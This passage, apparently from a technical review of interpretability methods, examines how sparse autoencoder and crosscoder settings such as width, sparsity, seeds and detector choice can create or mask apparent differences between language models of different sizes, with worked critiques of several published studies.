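$$r_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad r_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i^2, \qquad r_{SL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i q_i,$$

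for two runs on the small model, two runs on the large model, and one run on each. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$r_{SL} \le \sqrt{r_S\,r_L}.$$

If the seed baselines are 60 percent for the small model and 45 percent for the large one, the cross-size rate can't exceed 52 percent, so an observed rate of 40 percent is about three-quarters of the maximum. Someone who ignored the baselines would greatly overstate the difference by concluding that 60 percent of the small model's latents have no counterpart in the large model.

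The limit is less useful when the widths differ. As a share of the small model's latents, it is $\sqrt{r_S\,r_L\,n_L/n_S}$. If the large model's dictionary is four times as wide as the small model's, the limit in this example rises above 100 percent and so excludes no possible result.

All three rates must also come from the same matching method. Published seed baselines mostly use cosine similarity, but comparisons across model sizes need correlations or a similar measure. A researcher should remeasure the seed baselines with correlations, using the same text, filters and cutoff.

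Released suites rarely include repeat runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Two of its dictionaries with the same shape may therefore match partly because they started from the same weights. This could also inflate the measured similarity between dictionaries for the base and instruct versions of a model. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds, but only for one combination of width and L0. The baselines from Paulo and Belrose and from Gerasimov and colleagues may also be slightly too high, because each study used the same data order for all its runs, as Lim and colleagues did.

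### Training one dictionary on both models

Using a shared dictionary avoids having to match latents between separately trained dictionaries. For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* used one dictionary for all of a model's training checkpoints.

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs two models' activations on the same text from one set of latents. Each latent $j$ has a single activation $f_j$ but a separate direction for each model, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. These directions can have different numbers of entries, so the models can have different hidden sizes. With an L1 penalty, training minimizes

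$$\lVert x^A-\hat{x}^A\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\right).$$

The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the latent. The *relative decoder norm* is

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared latent, a value near 1 suggests one specific to model A, and a value near 0 suggests one specific to model B. Differences in activation scale can shift these values, so researchers need to rescale activations before comparing models.

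*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a stricter kind of shared dictionary, which encodes activations from any one of several models into latents and uses those latents to reconstruct the activations of all the models. This should favor concepts that all the models represent, because if only the large model represents a concept, the small model's activations don't contain the information needed to reconstruct it.

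### Latents that only appear to be specific to one model

An L1 penalty can make a crosscoder classify shared concepts as specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

*Complete shrinkage* occurs when one model represents a concept so weakly that the penalty reduces the latent's contribution in that model to 0. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the large model and 0.3 in the small one. An L1 penalty reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$, as in the earlier ReLU example, so with $\lambda = 0.6$ the large model's contribution falls to 0.7 and the small model's to 0. The latent then looks specific to the large model, although the small model also represents the concept.

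In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses separate latents for the same concept in each model. If the concept has a strength of 1 in both models, it adds $2\lambda$ to the L1 penalty whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent or two separate ones, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does favor it, because BatchTopK limits the number of active latents and a shared latent counts as one instead of two.

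Minder and colleagues looked for both problems in crosscoders with an L0 of 100, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For every apparently chat-only latent, they found the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model. To identify the cause of false cases, they calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions, where decoupling should show up, and for its errors, where shrinkage should.

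Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed this test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. Minder and colleagues then added the chat-side contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They measured how much closer this brought the resulting predictions to those the chat model makes from its own activations, over nine early tokens of each response.

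With BatchTopK, the half of the selected latents with the most chat-specific decoder norms closed 50 percent of the gap, compared with 6 percent for the other half. With L1, ranking latents by decoder norm didn't identify the more important half.

The experiment compared two versions of one model, but the same problem could easily affect comparisons across model sizes. Shrinkage would affect concepts that the small model represents weakly, and a researcher could mistake these concepts for ones that appear only in larger models.

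### Latents that only appear to be shared

BatchTopK largely avoids these errors, but crosscoders have the opposite bias. Training favors shared latents because they reduce reconstruction error in both models instead of only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken found this in crosscoders with 131,072 latents and $k = 200$, trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, so they still contributed to Qwen's reconstruction.

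A *dedicated feature crosscoder* reserves some latents for each model and sets those latents' directions in the other model to zero. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, it found more of the concepts that only one model had. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. But it generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts in the reserved groups.

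Reserving latents for each model is useful for finding differences between the models but unsuitable for counting them, because the researcher decides how many latents to reserve. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. They checked promising latents by using a separately trained linear map to translate each latent's direction into the other model, then testing whether steering with it had the same effect there.

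The results also varied across the five runs, which reserved 1, 3 or 5 percent of latents, with three seeds at 5 percent. A latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives appeared for Qwen in every run. A latent for American exceptionalism appeared for Llama in four runs, and more specific pro-China latents appeared in only two or three.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared models of different sizes, GPT-OSS-20B and an 8B DeepSeek model based on Qwen3. They found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS-20B. The models have different developers and training, so there is no reason to attribute this difference to size.

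### A shared dictionary still needs a width and an L0

A crosscoder gives both models the same width and L0, but these settings still affect which latents look shared. Suppose a token evokes 100 concepts in the small model, and the same 100 plus another 50 in the large one, all equally strong and perpendicular. A latent for a shared concept removes two units of squared error, one in each model, while a latent for one of the extra 50 removes only one. With $k = 100$, training would favor the shared concepts and leave out the other 50, so the models would appear to have the same concepts. Setting $k = 150$ would reveal the difference.

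A narrow crosscoder has a similar problem. When there aren't enough latents for every concept, a latent that helps both models is usually more useful than one that helps only one. This fits the artificial test, in which ordinary crosscoders missed the most model-specific concepts at small widths.

Extra width can make latents appear shared in another way. Suppose the large model represents each season separately, while the small model has only one direction for all four. A wide crosscoder could learn latents for spring, summer, autumn and winter, using information from the large model to determine which one fires. In the small model, all four latents would point in the same direction. Their relative norms could still be close to 0.5, so the usual test would count four shared concepts. Comparing the latents' directions within each model would show that only the large model separates the seasons.

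Nobody has tested these effects properly across model sizes. Minder and colleagues say the effects of width and sparsity on their results are unknown, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used only one width and one $k$ for their language models. A useful experiment would train crosscoders on small and large models from the same family at several widths and values of $k$, with more than one random seed at each setting.

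## How width and sparsity can create or hide differences between model sizes

Width alone can make two models look different. Suppose a small and a large model represent the same 16,000 concepts, made up of 1,000 broad concepts with 15 subtypes each. Every latent stands for one concept, and dictionaries cover the broad concepts first because they occur more often. The large model's hidden size is four times the small one's, so a researcher who keeps the expansion factor equal trains 4,000 latents on the small model and 16,000 on the large one. Latents for subtypes then make up 75 percent of the small model's dictionary and 94 percent of the large model's, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the large model has more specialized concepts.

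Now suppose the large model really does have twice as many concepts, and the researcher gives both models 16,000 latents.

| Concepts in the model | Latents | Broad | Specific | Share specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 broad, 15,000 subtypes | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 1,000 broad, 15,000 subtypes | 16,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 94% |
| 2,000 broad, 30,000 subtypes | 16,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 88% |

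Both 16,000-latent dictionaries are full, so counting latents shows no difference between the models. The share of specific latents is even lower in the large model, although every broad concept still has 15 subtypes. With 32,000 latents each, the difference would appear, because the small model would have only enough concepts for half of its latents. In real training, the other half might learn combinations of concepts, so a researcher couldn't rely on finding them unused.

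Sparsity can also hide or create differences between model sizes. A shared $k$ gives both models the same number of active latents, even if a token evokes more concepts in the large model. Scaling $k$ with hidden size gives the large model more active latents, even if a token evokes no more concepts in it than in the small one.

A share also depends on the total number of latents in the dictionary. If two dictionaries each have 500 latents for names of cities, those latents make up 3.1 percent of a dictionary with 16,384 latents and 1.5 percent of one with 32,768. Reporting the count next to the share reveals this problem, but not the one in the first example, where both the count and the share of specific latents rise with width.

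### Do single-word latents become rarer in larger models?

Effects like these could have produced a trend that Cho and colleagues report, in which larger models have a smaller share of latents that respond to a single word. They examined the 20 tokens that activate each latent most. They counted a latent if its second-highest activation was at most 70 percent of its highest, at least 12 of the 20 tokens were the same word or its variants, and the top token was a complete word. The share was 1.48 percent in GPT-2 Small, 0.47 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

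The GPT-2 figure is hard to compare with the other two. Its dictionaries come from a different project and have an expansion factor of 32, compared with 7.1 for Gemma 2 2B. The 1.48 percent comes from dividing the 364 latents found in all 12 layers combined by the width of one layer's dictionary, so the average per layer is 0.12 percent. If the Gemma figures are averages across layers, GPT-2 has the lowest share of the three. If they are totals like GPT-2's, the decline per layer is steeper than it looks, because the larger models have more layers. Cho and colleagues base their inference about size on the two Gemma models.

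That comparison is much cleaner because the models share a tokenizer and both dictionaries come from Gemma Scope. The dictionaries also have the same width and training length, so the denominator is the same. However, the 9B model's larger hidden size reduces the expansion factor from 7.1 to 4.6, and a relatively narrower dictionary might have less room for latents that respond to one word.

Cho and colleagues measured the effect of width in GPT-2. The share rose from 0.8 percent at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48 percent at 32, or roughly as the width to the power 0.3. If the expansion factor is what matters, and Gemma follows the same rule, the predicted ratio between the 9B and 2B shares is well above the observed one:

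$$\left(\frac{4.57}{7.11}\right)^{0.3} \approx 0.88, \qquad \frac{0.14}{0.47} \approx 0.30.$$

A difference in expansion factor would explain a ratio of 0.30 only if the share grew as the expansion factor to the power 2.7. The larger model's dictionary may also be more crowded than its expansion factor suggests, since the number of concepts could grow faster than the hidden size. But with an exponent of 0.3, the 9B model would need more than 50 times as many concepts as the 2B model to produce the observed ratio, so a width effect as weak as the one in GPT-2 can't account for the decline.

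This doesn't show that the decline comes from the models themselves. The exponent comes from a single model in which 91 percent of the single-word latents are in the first layer, and it could be quite different in Gemma. Differences in L0 could also explain the decline, because Gemma Scope's L0s aren't matched across models. A lower L0 in one dictionary could change which activations remain nonzero, and so which latents pass the test.

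Cho and colleagues varied L0 at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries with 18,432 latents. The number of single-word latents stayed between 169 and 180 as $k$ rose from 25 to 100, but they used a different detector for this test, which left the count almost no room to rise. It compares each latent's direction with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A latent qualifies if its best match has a cosine similarity above 0.2 and stands out from the second-best match more than it does for 99 percent of the layer's latents. The detector can therefore select at most 1 percent of the layer, or about 184 latents.

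The two detectors also give different results for the effect of model size. The last row below shows totals of the layer-by-layer counts that Cho and colleagues report for the direction-based detector.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 16,384 | 1.00 |
| Expansion factor | 7.1 | 4.6 | 0.64 |
| Single-word latents, by activations | 0.47% | 0.14% | 0.30 |
| Single-word latents, by direction | 0.62% | 0.55% | 0.89 |

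The ratio of 0.89 almost exactly matches the prediction from the expansion factor, but the match is weak evidence because a detector that can never select more than 1 percent of latents will tend to select similar shares in any two models.

Mixing detectors may also explain the steeper trend that Cho and colleagues report for the first layer alone, from 1.35 percent in GPT-2 to 0.50 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.01 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma 2 2B figure matches the 82 latents that the direction-based detector finds in that layer, while the GPT-2 figure comes from the activation-based detector. The direction-based detector finds 76 latents, or 0.46 percent, in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B, so the two Gemma models barely differ when both are measured with it.

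Researchers could settle most of this with existing dictionaries. Running the activation-based detector on both of Gemma Scope's all-layer widths for each model, with L0s matched as closely as possible, would give a width exponent for each model. If the 9B share stays near a third of the 2B share after adjusting for width, the difference probably lies in the models. If the 9B share catches up in the wider dictionary, the 16K dictionary was too narrow for the 9B model.

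### A 46-fold gap between two suites

Cho and colleagues found a much larger gap between two models of similar size. Single-word latents, as identified by the activation-based detector, were 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionaries come from Llama Scope. The Llama share works out to about 0.003 percent, or one latent in a dictionary of 32,768.

Most of this gap seems to come from the detector. The Llama Scope dictionaries use TopK during training and JumpReLU afterwards, and Cho and colleagues say this conversion changes the distribution of activations the detector depends on. With the direction-based detector, they found 2,872 single-word latents across Llama's 32 layers. All fired on the expected token at least once in a sample of 4,096 passages, and deleting them lowered the model's score for that token in 88 percent of cases.

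The direction-based shares are 0.27 percent for Llama and 0.55 percent for Gemma 2 9B, so the gap shrinks from 46-fold to twofold. The remaining twofold gap is the denominator effect, since both models average about 90 single-word latents per layer and Llama's dictionaries are twice as wide. The equal counts don't prove that the models are alike, because the detector can select up to 328 latents per layer in Llama and only 164 in Gemma, and Llama's single-word latents are much more concentrated in the early layers.

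Cho and colleagues themselves treat the 46-fold gap only as motivation and rely on comparisons within one model for their conclusions about dictionary families.

### A size trend that depends on the dictionary family

Those comparisons involve deleting single-word latents one at a time. Cho and colleagues subtract a latent's contribution from the activation and measure how far the word falls in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. They also compute a second ranking by applying the model's output matrix to the activation at the layer where they made the deletion. They count a word as *recovered* if its rank in this second ranking stays within twice its original value. A high recovery rate suggests that other latents carry the same information.

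| Subject model | Google's dictionaries | BatchTopK dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 90.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.1% | – |

With Google's dictionaries, recovery falls steadily as the models get larger, as if larger models relied more on each latent. With BatchTopK dictionaries, recovery is practically the same for the 1B and 2B models, so the apparent trend between those two depends on who trained the dictionaries. Google also changed its training method between the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 suites, so the method varies even within the first column.

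Cho and colleagues compared the two families using 627 pairs of latents, one from each family, matched by word, layer and model. Deleting the BatchTopK latent lowered the word by 278 ranks on average, compared with 196 for Google's. But the BatchTopK dictionaries have 32,768 latents and Google's have 16,384, so width may have contributed to the difference.

A second test compared TopK with JumpReLU at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, holding the width at 18,432. The JumpReLU latents did more damage, 311 ranks compared with 200 for TopK. Google's dictionaries also use JumpReLU, so the activation function alone can't explain why they did less damage than BatchTopK in the first test. Cho and colleagues conclude that the training data, the width or some other part of the recipe must be responsible.

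The value of $k$ strongly affects this kind of measurement. In the TopK dictionaries with 18,432 latents, deleting a single-word latent lowered the word's score by an average of 0.152 at $k = 25$ and 0.036 at $k = 100$. In JumpReLU dictionaries, the decrease stayed near 0.04 at L0s from 14 to 95. Someone who used TopK with $k = 25$ for a small model and $k = 100$ for a large one could find a fourfold drop in the importance of individual latents that was due only to $k$.

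Pairing latents by word would also work across model sizes. Gemma 2 2B and 9B have the same tokenizer, so a researcher could train sparse autoencoders on both with the same recipe and delete latents for the same words at the same relative depth. Repeating this at two widths and two values of $k$ would show whether the larger model really depends more on each latent.

### Attention roles in Gemma and Llama

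Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, classify latents by their effect on the next layer's attention, without running any text through the model. An attention head compares the *query* vector at one position with the *key* vectors at other positions to determine how much it reads from each. Liu and Deng pass each latent's direction through a head's query and key matrices, then calculate how much attention each latent would give to every other latent in the dictionary. A *query specialist* gives more than 95 percent of its attention to ten latents in at least one head. A *key hub* receives, on average, more than 25 percent of the attention of the ten latents that attend to it most.

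| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hubs | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

These labels correspond to effects in the running models. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama, deleting a query specialist changed the relevant attention pattern more than deleting a comparable latent in at least 93 percent of pairs at every layer tested. It is still unclear why Llama has so few query specialists.

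A larger share of latents are query specialists in Gemma 2 9B than in Llama, and Liu and Deng suspect that Llama's wider dictionary is partly responsible. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 latents and Gemma's has 16,384, so the same number of specialists would be half as large a share in Llama. Gemma's share is 5.5 times Llama's, but it has only 2.8 times as many specialists, about 8,800 compared with 3,200.

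Width also makes the test harder to pass, because every latent in the dictionary competes for attention. A latent that just passes in a dictionary of 16,384 gives its top ten targets 95 percent of its attention, 19 times as much as all the others combined. Doubling the number of competing latents cuts that ratio to 9.5, so the top ten get about 90 percent and the latent fails. If the wider dictionary has also split each target in two, the original 95 percent is spread over 20 latents and the top ten get only about 48 percent.

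Liu and Deng report results for several cutoffs, so we can estimate how much these effects matter. In the table, Gemma's cutoff stays at 95 percent, and Llama's is lowered to offset its greater width.

| What the extra width does | Llama cutoff | Llama query specialists | Gemma count divided by Llama count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 3,195 | 2.8 |
| Doubles the competitors | 90% | 3,837 | 2.3 |
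| Also splits each target in two | 50% | 6,927 | 1.3 |

The gap nearly closes in the last row, but only if the specialists themselves haven't split. If they have, the Llama count includes duplicates, and comparing shares is fairer. Gemma's share of 53.8 percent is still 2.5 times Llama's 21.1 percent at the lower cutoff. Width could explain much of the original difference, but probably not all of it.

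Liu and Deng also give a derivation of how splitting weakens a latent. If two latents share one direction $x$ as $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, each gets only a fraction of the original attention score. The derivation leaves out normalization, but their test rescales every direction before calculating scores, which cancels $\alpha$. The argument works better when the split latents point in different directions. If a head reads only what they have in common, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the original latent, their scores are half as high as the original. Attention depends exponentially on the score, so the share of attention going to a latent's top ten targets could fall from 95 percent to about 5 percent.

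None of this explains why the share of query specialists rises from 39.5 percent in Gemma 2 2B to 53.8 percent in Gemma 2 9B, but the number of attention heads might. The 9B model has 16 heads per layer and the 2B has eight, so each latent in the 9B model has twice as many chances to qualify as one. If the heads were independent, doubling them would raise the share to about 63 percent, which is more than the observed increase. Reporting the share per head would remove this effect. The number of heads can't explain Llama's low share, since Llama has 32 per layer.

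The study's measure of meaning could hide a difference instead. Liu and Deng call a latent *semantic* if the tokens it promotes are similar in spelling and embedding and a few of them stand out strongly. For each model, they set each cutoff at the median for one layer, then apply it to all layers. By this measure, 24.0 percent of latents are semantic in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 percent in 9B. These percentages are similar partly because half of the latents in the reference layer pass each cutoff in any model. The median spelling similarity was higher in the 9B model (0.195) than in the 2B model (0.157). The two models share a vocabulary, so using one spelling cutoff for both would be a fairer test.

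Gemma Scope includes a 32K dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which is a suitable control for the comparison with Llama because Llama's dictionary has the same width. If the share of query specialists in this dictionary falls most of the way to Llama's level at a similar depth, width is the main cause of the difference. If the share stays near 50 percent, the cause is some other difference between the models or in how the two teams trained their dictionaries.

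### Reconstructing the output matrix

*Sparse Readout Prism* applies sparse autoencoders to a model's *unembedding matrix* instead of its activations. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and the row's dot product with the final hidden state is that token's score. The autoencoder reconstructs each row from a few latents. The main test compares the difference between two tokens' scores before and after reconstruction. A case passes if the same token scores higher and the error in the difference is below 50 percent. *Coverage* is the share of cases that pass.

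| Method | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Readout Prism | 75.4% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| k-means dictionary | 58.5% | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| Regression on similar rows | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.9% |

Coverage rises a little with model size in the first row. The 95 percent intervals for the 2B model (75.9 to 79.8) and the 9B model (79.2 to 83.1) overlap slightly.

Whether the settings could explain the rise in coverage from 2B to 9B depends on whether the dictionaries have the same width or the same expansion factor. The 2B dictionary has 65,536 latents with $k = 256$, an expansion factor of 32. A 9B dictionary of the same width has an expansion factor of only 16, and $k = 256$ is a smaller share of the model's hidden size. Fewer latents per dimension should normally make reconstruction worse, so at equal width the dictionary can't easily explain the higher coverage.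 *Sparse Readout Prism* describes its main reconstruction tests as using an equal expansion factor. In that case, the 9B dictionary would have 131,072 latents, and the extra width could explain the improvement.

The k-means method, which forms its directions by clustering similar rows, is a useful comparison because it used 65,536 directions and 256 active coefficients per row at every model size. Its coverage rose by 2.3 points from 2B to 9B, compared with 3.2 for the sparse autoencoder, so most of the increase seems possible without extra width, although the k-means intervals overlap too. Regression on similar rows, which doesn't use a dictionary, gave its best result on the smallest model.

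Matching expansion factors may also be a mistake here. A dictionary for activations has to cover whatever concepts a model can represent, but this one only has to cover a fixed list of tokens. Models in one family usually have the same vocabulary, so dictionaries of equal width have the same number of tokens per latent.

Another possible cause is the test itself. Coverage allows an error of up to half the original score difference, so large differences are easier to reconstruct within that limit. If the 9B model has larger score differences, its coverage could be higher even when its reconstruction is no better. Comparing only cases with similar score differences would remove this advantage, if the overall scale of scores is also similar. To isolate width, a researcher would need 9B dictionaries with 65,536 and 131,072 latents at the same $k$, and then a second value of $k$ at each width.

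*Sparse Readout Prism* also tests whether latents can identify which sense of a word a text uses, such as the insect or software sense of "bug". The model itself provides a control for this comparison.

| Information available to the classifier | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight latents per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 2.4 |
| All latents | 94.7% | 97.0% | 2.3 |
| Full hidden state | 95.8% | 97.1% | 1.3 |

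The bottom row involves no dictionary, so its 1.3-point difference is the best estimate of how much better the larger model separates the senses. The remaining difference of about one point could come from the dictionaries. For example, a dictionary with a lower expansion factor may split each sense into fewer latents, so eight latents capture more of that sense. These differences are small, so confirming them would require repeated runs with different seeds.

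The available seed study covers only the 2B model. Three dictionaries with an expansion factor of 32 and $k = 256$ recovered 74.9 percent of one another's shared token groups, compared with 72.0 percent for dictionaries with an expansion factor of 16 and $k = 128$. This 2.9-point difference is about as large as the three-point coverage gap between the 2B and 9B models. The two measures aren't the same, but a gap this small between models clearly can't be interpreted without considering the dictionary.

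### More latents in larger models when both settings scale

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of latents grows with model size, the opposite kind of trend from the single-word study. The method trains one dictionary on activations from several layers. For each token, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which layer's activation matters most for predicting the next token, and selects that layer.

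They set the width at eight times the hidden size, scaled $k$ roughly in proportion, and used 100 million training tokens for each model. The average latent therefore fires about equally often in every model and gets about the same number of training examples.

| Subject model | d | Width | k | Latents counted | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
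| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The latent count grows 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and Zeng and colleagues infer that larger models contain more factors that a dictionary can separate. Random variation isn't a concern, since the 1B model's count varied by only about 46 latents across three seeds. Tripling the training data raised that model's count by about 5 percent.

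Width increases only 4.6-fold, so it explains only part of the growth in the number of latents counted. That growth also differs greatly between the two model families. From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises 2.6-fold while the width doubles, so the share of latents counted rises only from 32 to 43 percent. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to 7B, the count rises 31-fold while the width rises fourfold. The large overall growth therefore depends mostly on one unusually low count, 433 for the 0.5B model.

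The counting rule could explain that low number. Zeng and colleagues describe the latents they count as interpretable, but the count only requires an activation above 15 and at least four active contexts in 10 million tokens. In the 0.5B model, 99.9 percent of latents fired at least once, so most were active but didn't pass the filter.

An activation cutoff of 15 is stricter for the smaller model. Before training, Zeng and colleagues rescale each activation vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 30 in the 0.5B model and 64 in the 8B model. The cutoff is therefore half the vector's length in the 0.5B model and less than a quarter in the 8B model. If a concept accounts for 10 percent of the squared length in both models, its latent has an activation of $\sqrt{0.1\,d}$. This is 9.5 in the small model and 20.2 in the large one, so only the large model's latent passes the cutoff.

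Scaling $k$ may offset some of this bias. If active latents are nearly perpendicular, their squared activations add up to about $d$, so the average squared activation is about $d/k$, which is 28 or 32 in all four models. The average active latent is then about equally far below the cutoff in each model. But the rule selects unusually strong activations, and the strongest latents may keep the same share of the total length even when more latents are active.

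Examples from the 1B model suggest that the bias could be large. Zeng and colleagues list three of the strongest activations for each of eight latents, with values between 17 and 25. If these activations were the same fraction of the vector's length in the 0.5B model, they would be between 11 and 16, and only three of the eight latents would have any listed activation above 15.

The method also has more layers to choose from in the larger model. Zeng and colleagues let it choose from the middle half of each model's layers, which is nine layers in the 1B model and 17 in the 8B. A dictionary that draws on more layers may find more kinds of latents, even if each layer represents no more than a layer of the smaller model does. On the 1B model alone, their method found 1.8 times as many latents that passed the filter as an ordinary TopK dictionary of the same width, so the choice of activations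 can change the count.

A researcher could run the first control without new training by recounting the latents with a cutoff proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping the cutoff at 15 for the 1B model would set it at about 10 for the 0.5B, 20 for the 7B and 21 for the 8B. If the 0.5B count then rises to around 30 percent of its width, the original cutoff produced most of the trend.

If a large gap remains, the next step is to vary the settings within each model. Each Qwen model could have dictionaries with 7,168 and 28,672 latents, at $k = 32$ and $k = 128$, trained on the same number of layers at matching relative depths. A higher count for the 7B model in all four combinations would be good evidence that it has more for a dictionary to find. If the gap appears only when the 7B model has the wider dictionary or the higher $k$, the settings are the more likely cause.
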